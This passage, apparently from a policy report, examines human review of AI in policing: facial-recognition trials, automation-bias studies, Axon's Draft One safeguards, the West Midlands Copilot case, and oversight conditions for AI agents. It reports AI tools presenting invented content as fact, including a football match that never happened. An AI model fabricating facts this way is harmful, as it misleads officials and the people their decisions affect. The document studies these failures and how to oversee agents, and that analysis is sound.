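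The street officers were sometimes right to ignore the control room. In one of the two arrests, control room staff had rejected a correct match. Since nobody checked the identity of people whose alerts were rejected, we can't tell how many other wanted people officers let go.

Tony Thompson (2019) reported Fussey and Murray's figures under the headline *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, and noted that the Met attacked the findings. The headline overstates the error rate because it counts as errors all 34 alerts that were never confirmed, including those for the four people lost in the crowd. Among the people whose identity officers checked, 64 per cent had been wrongly matched. That is still a poor result for human review, because officers had judged these matches credible.

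The trials don't show that officers accepted bad matches because they thought facial recognition was inevitable. Time pressure, overconfident briefings and a wish to catch wanted people are enough to explain what they did. None of the experiments on human review described here measured whether reviewers thought a tool would stay in use, so they can't show whether that belief is linked to weak review.

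### Reviewing what a language model writes

Reviewing a report drafted by a language model is different from reviewing a face match. The report contains dozens of claims, most of them right, and officers have no similarity score to help them decide which ones to doubt.

In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated report of it that contained errors. The errors distorted their memory and perceptions of the incident, according to the researchers' conference paper, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026). Two safeguards, including actively reviewing the report, gave only partial protection.

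A rule that officers must check AI drafts against what they remember has a serious weakness, because an officer who reads the draft first may start to remember its errors and then honestly confirm them. An officer who attended the incident should remember it better than someone who read a summary. But officers write many similar reports and may not get to one until the end of a long shift, which could weaken that memory.

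Doctors have taken part in far more of these experiments than police have. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model, and their accuracy rose with its help from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Physicians who had been wrong accepted a correct answer from the model 77 per cent of the time when it came with a citation they thought supported it, against 34 per cent without such a citation. But physicians who had been right resisted a wrong answer only 35 per cent of the time when they thought a citation supported it, against 92 per cent without one.

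Some of that gap may exist because physicians who already found an answer convincing read its sources more generously. Even so, it should concern intelligence analysts, who are trained to ask for sources, because a summary that cites a real document for a wrong conclusion may be more dangerous than one that cites nothing.

Labelling a text as AI-written may make readers more suspicious of the whole document without helping them find the mistakes in it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes experiments by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators preferred identical academic texts when the label said that a human had written them, even if the label was false.

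Doctors can also resist bad advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists used an AI system to examine tissue. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 of these met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's mistake. The pathologists were doing their usual work and had the tissue in front of them, so they could check the AI's answer directly. An officer deciding whether a stranger in a crowd is the man in an old custody photograph has much less evidence.

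### Making review work better

Defenders of human review can reply that these failures come from bad conditions, and that reviewers will catch far more errors if they are trained, form their own opinion first, and have enough time and the authority to refuse. The evidence for this is mixed.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where workers earn more by finishing quickly. All four that found no automation bias used specialists doing tasks from their own field. Specialists may therefore be much better reviewers than the typical experiment suggests.

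Police experience isn't the same as skill at comparing strangers' faces, though. ID Tech Wire's *Facial Recognition Most Effective When Humans and Machines Put Their Heads Together* (2018) describes a study of 184 people, 87 of them trained in forensic face comparison. One expert working with an algorithm did better than two experts. A force could use such experts to search stored images, when there may be days to decide, but it would struggle to put one beside every camera van. The ICO's audits found that some British forces still had to improve even basic training.

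Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) similarly reports that physicians seldom switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one, but were easier to mislead when the AI's output came early. The order may matter less than these findings suggest, since *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

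In policing, the main obstacle is practical. An alert already contains the machine's answer, so an officer can't judge the match before seeing it. The street officers in Romford received the same alert at the same moment as the control room, so they were not the independent check they appeared to be. Officers could write down what they remember before opening an AI-drafted report, but forces buy these tools to reduce officers' writing, so this safeguard would remove much of the benefit. A force that adopted the tool because of its workload has a strong reason to drop the safeguard.

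**Time.** In Soho, an officer whose radio and tablet had both failed made a quick decision and ran after a man. The match was wrong, and a later comparison of the two pictures showed important differences that the officer had missed. Placing officers further from the cameras gives the control room longer to decide, but makes it easier to lose the person in the crowd. Extra time alone may not be enough, since Howard's volunteers had no time limit and the labels still influenced them. Reviewers of AI agents, which can take many steps between checks, may have even less time for each decision.

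The London trials are the best evidence on reviewers' authority to refuse a match, because control room staff could reject one but could not make the rejection final. None of the laboratory experiments compared reviewers who had the power to stop an action with reviewers who did not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. This suggests that an officer who has to justify a stop afterwards may check more carefully. An agency that tells its staff to treat a match as definitive, as ICE officials reportedly have, removes that reason to check.

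### Measuring review in real use

Most of the experiments lasted minutes or hours, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. The Dutch study, unusually, tested serving officers, but it asked them about imaginary crimes. Real stakes could make reviewers more careful, but could also make officers more reluctant to let a possible suspect go, as seems to have happened in London.

Agencies could find out whether human review catches the machine's errors by keeping records of each review. For a face match, a force would need to record the reviewer's decision, the time it took and what the identity check showed. For a written report, it would need to keep the AI's draft and compare it with the version the officer signed. According to EFF, Axon's Draft One, a tool that writes police reports, keeps no record of which parts the AI wrote. A police force that uses it can require officers to correct every draft,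 but has no way to count the errors they correct or miss.

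## Early deployments: general-purpose AI and agents in security agencies

Police in Britain and the United States already use general-purpose AI to draft reports, look up information and summarise files. There is much less public evidence of AI agents in police, border or intelligence work, so the record of simpler tools is the best guide to what could go wrong with agents.

### Tools in use and tools announced

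Watford (2026), in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind*, reports that American police departments increasingly use AI to draft reports and to search body camera footage, jail calls and case files, while state legislatures are still writing the rules. In Britain, more than 20 police forces were still using Microsoft's Copilot chat assistant after West Midlands Police blocked it, according to GB News' *Police STILL working with AI tool used to support Maccabi fan ban*.

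The Home Office wants forces to adopt more of these tools with the help of Police.AI, a national centre within the College of Policing that began work in April 2026. According to the Home Office factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), the centre's main jobs will be to test products on police data before forces use them, help forces with the cost of set-up and training, and publish a registry of the AI that forces have deployed.

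Police.AI will not judge whether it is ethical to use a tool, and chief constables will still decide what to deploy. The centre can therefore pay for adoption but can't forbid it, although a bad test result might persuade a chief to reject a tool. Ministers, however, don't currently support using AI to answer 999 emergency calls.

| Kind of tool | Evidence of use | Planned or on trial |
|---|---|---|
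| Report drafting | Axon's Draft One in American departments | AI-written witness statements in a British pilot |
| Chat assistants | Copilot in more than 20 British forces | "Full exploration" of Copilot by Police.AI, with governance and safeguards |
| Case files and disclosure | Trials of case file summaries | Police.AI's priorities for its first year |
| Redaction of recordings | Software that the Home Office has subsidised | Faster adoption by all forces |
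| AI agents | None named in the Home Office's factsheet | None named |

Police.AI is thus planning safeguards for Copilot that many forces already use.

The factsheet does mention robotic process automation, which 27 forces have used with Home Office funding. The software is easy to confuse with an AI agent, but it follows fixed steps, such as copying details from one database to another, whereas an agent chooses its next step.

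The evidence from border and intelligence agencies is no clearer. The US Department of Homeland Security lists an AI translation tool for immigration interviews, but the tool may not be an agent. The Pentagon's agreements with eight AI companies in May 2026 put the companies' systems on classified networks, but do not show how staff use them.

### Draft One and its missing drafts

Draft One drafts police reports from body camera audio. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the camera uploads its audio when the officer stops recording, software transcribes it, and about five minutes later the officer can ask for a draft. The officer enters the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and can type or dictate more details. Drafts are 200 to 800 words long.

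Axon's report-drafting program works from speech alone, so it misses anything that nobody said aloud. Axon therefore advises officers to describe what they see and decide while they are at the scene. This should make drafts more complete, but an officer's spoken interpretation can then end up in the report and look as if the recording had confirmed it.

The draft leaves bracketed gaps for missing information, which officers must deal with before submitting the report. Agencies can also switch on stricter checks:

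- The program inserts absurd sentences, such as one about a spy ring of trained squirrels, and the officer has to remove them.
- The officer must change a set share of the words, from 10 to 40 per cent, although agencies can make this only a recommendation.
- The program refuses certain kinds of case. It blocks felonies and incidents with an arrest unless the agency allows them.

The squirrels show whether an officer has read the draft, but not whether the officer would notice a plausible mistake, such as a threat nobody made. Moving words around counts as changing them, so an officer can meet the editing target without correcting anything. Officers also have to sign a statement that they have reviewed the report, but those who transfer the text into another system can copy up to half of it, in short pieces, before signing.

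Axon's Draft One, which uses AI to draft police reports, did not keep those drafts when EFF investigated it in July 2025. An Axon product manager had told customers that this was "by design" because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. In Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon defended the practice by pointing out that police have long kept only the final report. EFF rejects the comparison because a report that starts as an AI draft has two authors, and a court may need to know which of them wrote a disputed sentence.

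Axon's guide now describes an option, scheduled for release in December 2025, to keep the original draft. According to the guide, the option supports new laws that require agencies to keep these drafts. California legislators were considering such a law when EFF published its findings. Legislators therefore seem to have secured a safeguard that the company had deliberately left out.

The option is off by default, and Axon offers it only in the United States. A department that turns it on can compare the AI's draft with the final report and count the changes, which was impossible before. It would still need to check the footage to tell which changes corrected errors and which added information.

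The system also does not store what an officer types or dictates before the draft appears. If the draft mentions a threat that isn't on the recording, nobody can tell from the system's records whether the officer supplied it or the program invented it.

Axon has also improved its records of use. In 2025 police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they could not list the reports written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, could find more than 3,000 from about four months only because it required a notice in each one. The 2026 guide describes a usage report that covers a whole agency. The logs can also show when an officer relabels an incident to get around a block.

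It is less clear that the tool saves time. According to the R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026), a randomised trial by a University of South Carolina team in 2024 found no gain in efficiency, because officers spent any time they saved on checking the draft. In a follow-up study released in May 2026, the team found that AI-assisted reports scored lower on accuracy and on usefulness to investigators. The reports read like "a good college essay but a bad police report". The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* found that AI-written witness statements in a British pilot were harder to read than the average officer's, and that the AI invented some content in the first phase. The AI's developers were working on a second version, which may do better.

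Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuse any police narrative written with AI's help. This gives local police a strong reason not to buy such a tool, even if they want one. The prosecutors told police that they hope to be able to rely on AI reports in the near future, so the refusal applies to current products and is not meant to be permanent.

### West Midlands Police and the match that never happened

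On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa played the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham. Three weeks earlier, the city council's safety advisory group, which advises on risks at sports grounds, had recommended giving Maccabi fans no tickets. West Midlands Police had told the group that it preferred this option. The decision caused a political row, and on 24 October the force gave the group a written report to justify it.

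The report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United in November 2023, but no such match took place. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, investigated for the home secretary. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) says that someone at the force told inspectors the claim came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination", meaning false content that a language model presents as fact.

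The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the inspectors that the force did not use AI to prepare the report, and repeated this to MPs on 6 January 2026. He then admitted in a letter to the MPs that Copilot was the source, as reported in Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*.

The invented match probably did not cause the ban, because it first reached the safety group eight days after the group made its decision. The IOPC, which investigates police conduct in England and Wales, says the 24 October briefing underpinned the ban, but that doesn't fit Cooke's chronology. The invented match did matter to whether the ban stayed, because the group's chair wanted to use the report to consider the question afresh.

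AI may have influenced the original decision in another way. The force's view of Maccabi fans depended heavily on the disorder when the club played Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) refers to confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Whether those claims affected the ban depends on when someone made the query and who saw the results.

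Cooke lists eight inaccurate statements in the report and traces only one, about the West Ham match, to AI. The report claimed that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed, but Dutch commanders told the inspectors it was 1,200. It also accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into a river, but Dutch police described others throwing one Maccabi supporter into a canal. The force has no notes to check what the Dutch had said, because the officer on the video call disposed of them after writing an email.

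Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's assessment. Officers who already believed Maccabi fans were unusually dangerous accepted claims that fitted this belief, whether or not the claims came from AI.

Ordinary review should have caught the invented match, which could have been checked against a fixture list in a minute. The most senior level of the force approved the report, but some of the material had bypassed intelligence staff, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report.

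A member of staff appears to have used Copilot as a search tool, and nothing in the published evidence suggests that anyone used it because they thought police AI was inevitable. Staff who already have a general-purpose AI tool can start using it for sensitive work without anyone deciding that it is suitable, a problem that facial recognition rarely presents. An impact assessment tied to a purchase would miss this change in use.

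West Midlands Police has since barred AI from similar intelligence work. In August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a member of staff, who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It has not yet decided whether any of them has a case to answer.

Other forces kept Copilot. Inspectors now want chief constables to set up quality checks for any intelligence that staff produce with AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The College of Policing and Police.AI have produced a Copilot training course of about ten minutes, which tells staff to verify Copilot's output and not to use it for evidential material without specific approval. The rule on evidential material may not have covered the West Midlands report, which went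 to a council group and not a court. In October 2026 the IOPC was investigating a senior Derbyshire detective over alleged use of Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026).

### Relins and Birks's case for a pause

Sam Relins and Daniel Birks of the University of Leeds argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (July 2026) that the usual safeguards for police AI do not work on general-purpose models.

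To build a tool for a single task, such as matching faces, developers have to decide what counts as a correct answer, collect examples and measure the errors. Much of the evidence about the tool's safety comes from this work. With a general-purpose model, an agency can create a new use by writing an instruction, without anyone having to define a correct answer first, so testing becomes optional.

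It can also be hard to say what a correct answer would be. A case summary can omit the fact that matters even if every sentence in it is true. Bias is harder to count when it lies in the choice of words, such as calling one person "aggressive" and another "distressed" for the same behaviour. Asking the model to explain its answer may not help, because the explanation it generates can differ from what produced the answer.

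Relins and Birks's objection to human review goes beyond the finding that reviewers tend to trust the machine. A face match gives officers one piece of information to weigh against others, whereas a case summary does their analysis for them. To check the summary, officers would have to read the file and reach their own view, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. Relins and Birks conclude that a force cannot have both the full time savings and meaningful review.

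They also doubt that forces can protect people by banning AI only from high-stakes work. A routine incident summary becomes high-stakes when a supervisor relies on it to decide whether someone is in danger.

Relins and Birks expect police to adopt general-purpose AI and think its benefits are real. They still want forces to stop using it operationally until researchers have developed tests for particular police tasks and produced enough results. Forces would use single-purpose tools wherever those can do the job. An independent body would decide when the evidence was good enough and could suspend a tool, for example after the developer changed the model. Relins and Birks want these checks done before deployment because, as Collingridge warned, spending and dependence make a technology hard to abandon later. Like the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, they treat the expected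 spread of a technology as a reason for stricter conditions.

Police.AI could run some of the tests they want, but it is not the independent body they describe. The government has told it to help police adopt AI quickly, and it has no power to stop a force.

Relins and Birks's claim that checking an AI's work means redoing it is too strong. Suppose an AI summarises a 300-page file in 20 statements, each with a page reference. Checking the statements at two minutes each takes 40 minutes, while reading the file at two minutes a page takes ten hours. The quick check cannot reveal what the summary left out, which may matter most to a defendant. The claim therefore holds for omissions, but much less for names, dates and football fixtures.

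The quality of open-ended writing can be measured. The South Carolina researchers scored police reports written with and without AI and found a difference. Their result supports caution about Draft One, but it also suggests that the tests Relins and Birks call for are feasible.

Relins and Birks argue that general findings about these models transfer poorly, and that each deployment has to generate its own evidence. A pause would make that difficult if the evidence could come only from live police work, but forces could also run the AI on closed cases, or alongside officers who don't see its output. Police in Edmonton, Canada, did something similar in 2025 with facial recognition on body cameras. Officers got no alerts in the street, and investigators reviewed the footage afterwards.

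### The case for using it under supervision

Police are short of time. In Spokane, Washington, redacting one minute of footage takes staff about 11 minutes, according to the R Street Institute. The Home Office estimates that AI redaction tools would save the equivalent of 550 full-time staff a year if every force in England and Wales adopted them. Disclosure, the duty to give the defence relevant material, has also become much harder because the guidance dates from 1996, before smartphones. *Home Office backs AI-assisted disclosure reforms to reduce police bureaucracy* (Police Professional, 2026) reports that the government has accepted proposals to legislate for the use of AI in disclosure.

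In *AI in policing*, the data protection lawyer Barrett (2026) argues that refusing to use available technology can also do harm, for instance when police are looking for a missing person at high risk. He wants officers to keep using AI as a tool, but thinks that forces must first clean up their old records and teach staff what the systems get wrong. He considers agents especially dangerous because people may assume that a system that does a task the way a person does will also do it as well as a person.

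Barrett and the Leeds researchers both want forces to prepare before they rely on AI, but disagree about whether use can continue in the meantime. The answer may depend on the task, since a tool saves time only when:

time to do the task by hand > time to check the AI's work + time to correct it

Redaction is a promising use of AI because doing it by hand is slow and a reviewer can see a face the software failed to blur. Draft One does not seem to meet both conditions, at least in the 2024 trial. The College of Policing's *Evaluation of AI assistants for policing* describes a study with Greater Manchester Police and the British Transport Police that focuses on productivity. The study would be a good opportunity to measure checking time and missed errors as well, since counting only the drafting time saved would overstate the tool's benefit.

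### How much an agent gives people to check

Agents make checking harder because they produce many small decisions. Suppose an agent works through a backlog overnight and takes 400 actions, such as opening records, running searches and updating entries. If a person needs two minutes to check each action, checking them all takes more than 13 hours.

The agency might check a random sample instead. If four of the 400 actions were wrong, a 10 per cent sample would have a 0.9 chance of missing any particular error, and so about a 66 per cent chance (0.9⁴) of missing all four.

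| Share of actions checked | Time needed | Chance of including at least one of four errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 hour 20 minutes | About 34% |
| 25% | 3 hours 20 minutes | About 68% |
| 50% | 6 hours 40 minutes | About 94% |
| 100% | 13 hours 20 minutes | 100% |

These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every error they look at. If they recognised three-quarters of them, roughly the rate at which volunteers caught false "same person" labels on pairs of faces, the chance of finding at least one error in the 10 per cent sample would fall to about 27 per cent. Even a reviewer who checked all 400 actions would have about a one in three chance of finding all four errors (0.75⁴).

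Sampling is much better for monitoring an agent over time. If the agent made four errors every night, sampling 10 per cent of its work each night for ten nights would have about a 98 per cent chance of including at least one error. The agency would then know it had a problem, but too late to help most of the people affected.

Limited time is better used to check the actions that nobody can undo, such as sending intelligence to another force. If 20 of the 400 actions are irreversible, a person can review them all in 40 minutes. This works only if the agency has identified those actions in advance and the approver can see the source material. An approver who sees only the agent's summary could miss a mistake that the agent made 50 steps earlier.

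### Oversight conditions for agents

Each condition in the table below corresponds to an earlier failure. The versions for AI agents are inferences, because security agencies have published too little about agents in real use for anyone to know yet which conditions work.

| Condition | Inferred version for an agent | Earlier failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prior assessment | Test each task on closed cases, and again when the model changes | Essex Police relied partly on tests of another company's software; US immigration agents used a face-matching app before its assessment was complete |
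| Limited permissions | Give access only to the records and functions a task needs | Too many staff at the Dutch intelligence services could see too much bulk data |
| Logs | Record each instruction, source, action and model version, where the agent cannot alter them | Draft One did not keep its drafts; a West Midlands officer disposed of his notes |
| Approval before irreversible acts | Require a named person to approve them after seeing the sources | London control room staff sent out descriptions while still judging a match |
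| Outside audit | Give an independent body the logs and a right to repeat tests | Collin County's contract with Flock gave it no right to an audit |
| Power to stop | Let a named officer and a regulator halt the agent at once | London control room staff could reject a match, but street officers overruled them |
| Expiry date | End permission on a fixed date unless results justify renewal | Flock's contracts renew automatically; Los Angeles ran LASER for over seven years before a review exposed its faults |

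Requiring human approval before irreversible acts can't replace limiting an agent's permissions, because an agent can do harm just by reading a record. If it opens a confidential medical record, no later correction restores the patient's privacy. Having a person approve every search would bring back most of the work of checking, so the agency has to decide beforehand which records the agent can reach.

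Lock-in would make it hard to use a power to stop the agent. West Midlands Police was able to bar AI from intelligence work quickly, presumably because its analysts still knew how to work without it. A force that relied on an agent for disclosure could preserve its staff's ability to do the work by continuing to give them some cases. Their work could also be compared with the agent's when its permission came up for renewal.

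All of this takes time. In the example, approving the irreversible actions and checking a 10 per cent sample takes two hours a night, so an agent that saves less than that isn't worth having. A force that adopted an agent because it was overstretched will also be tempted to loosen the rules. Draft One's history suggests putting the most important conditions in law, since Axon began offering to keep drafts when legislation required it and still leaves that setting off by default.
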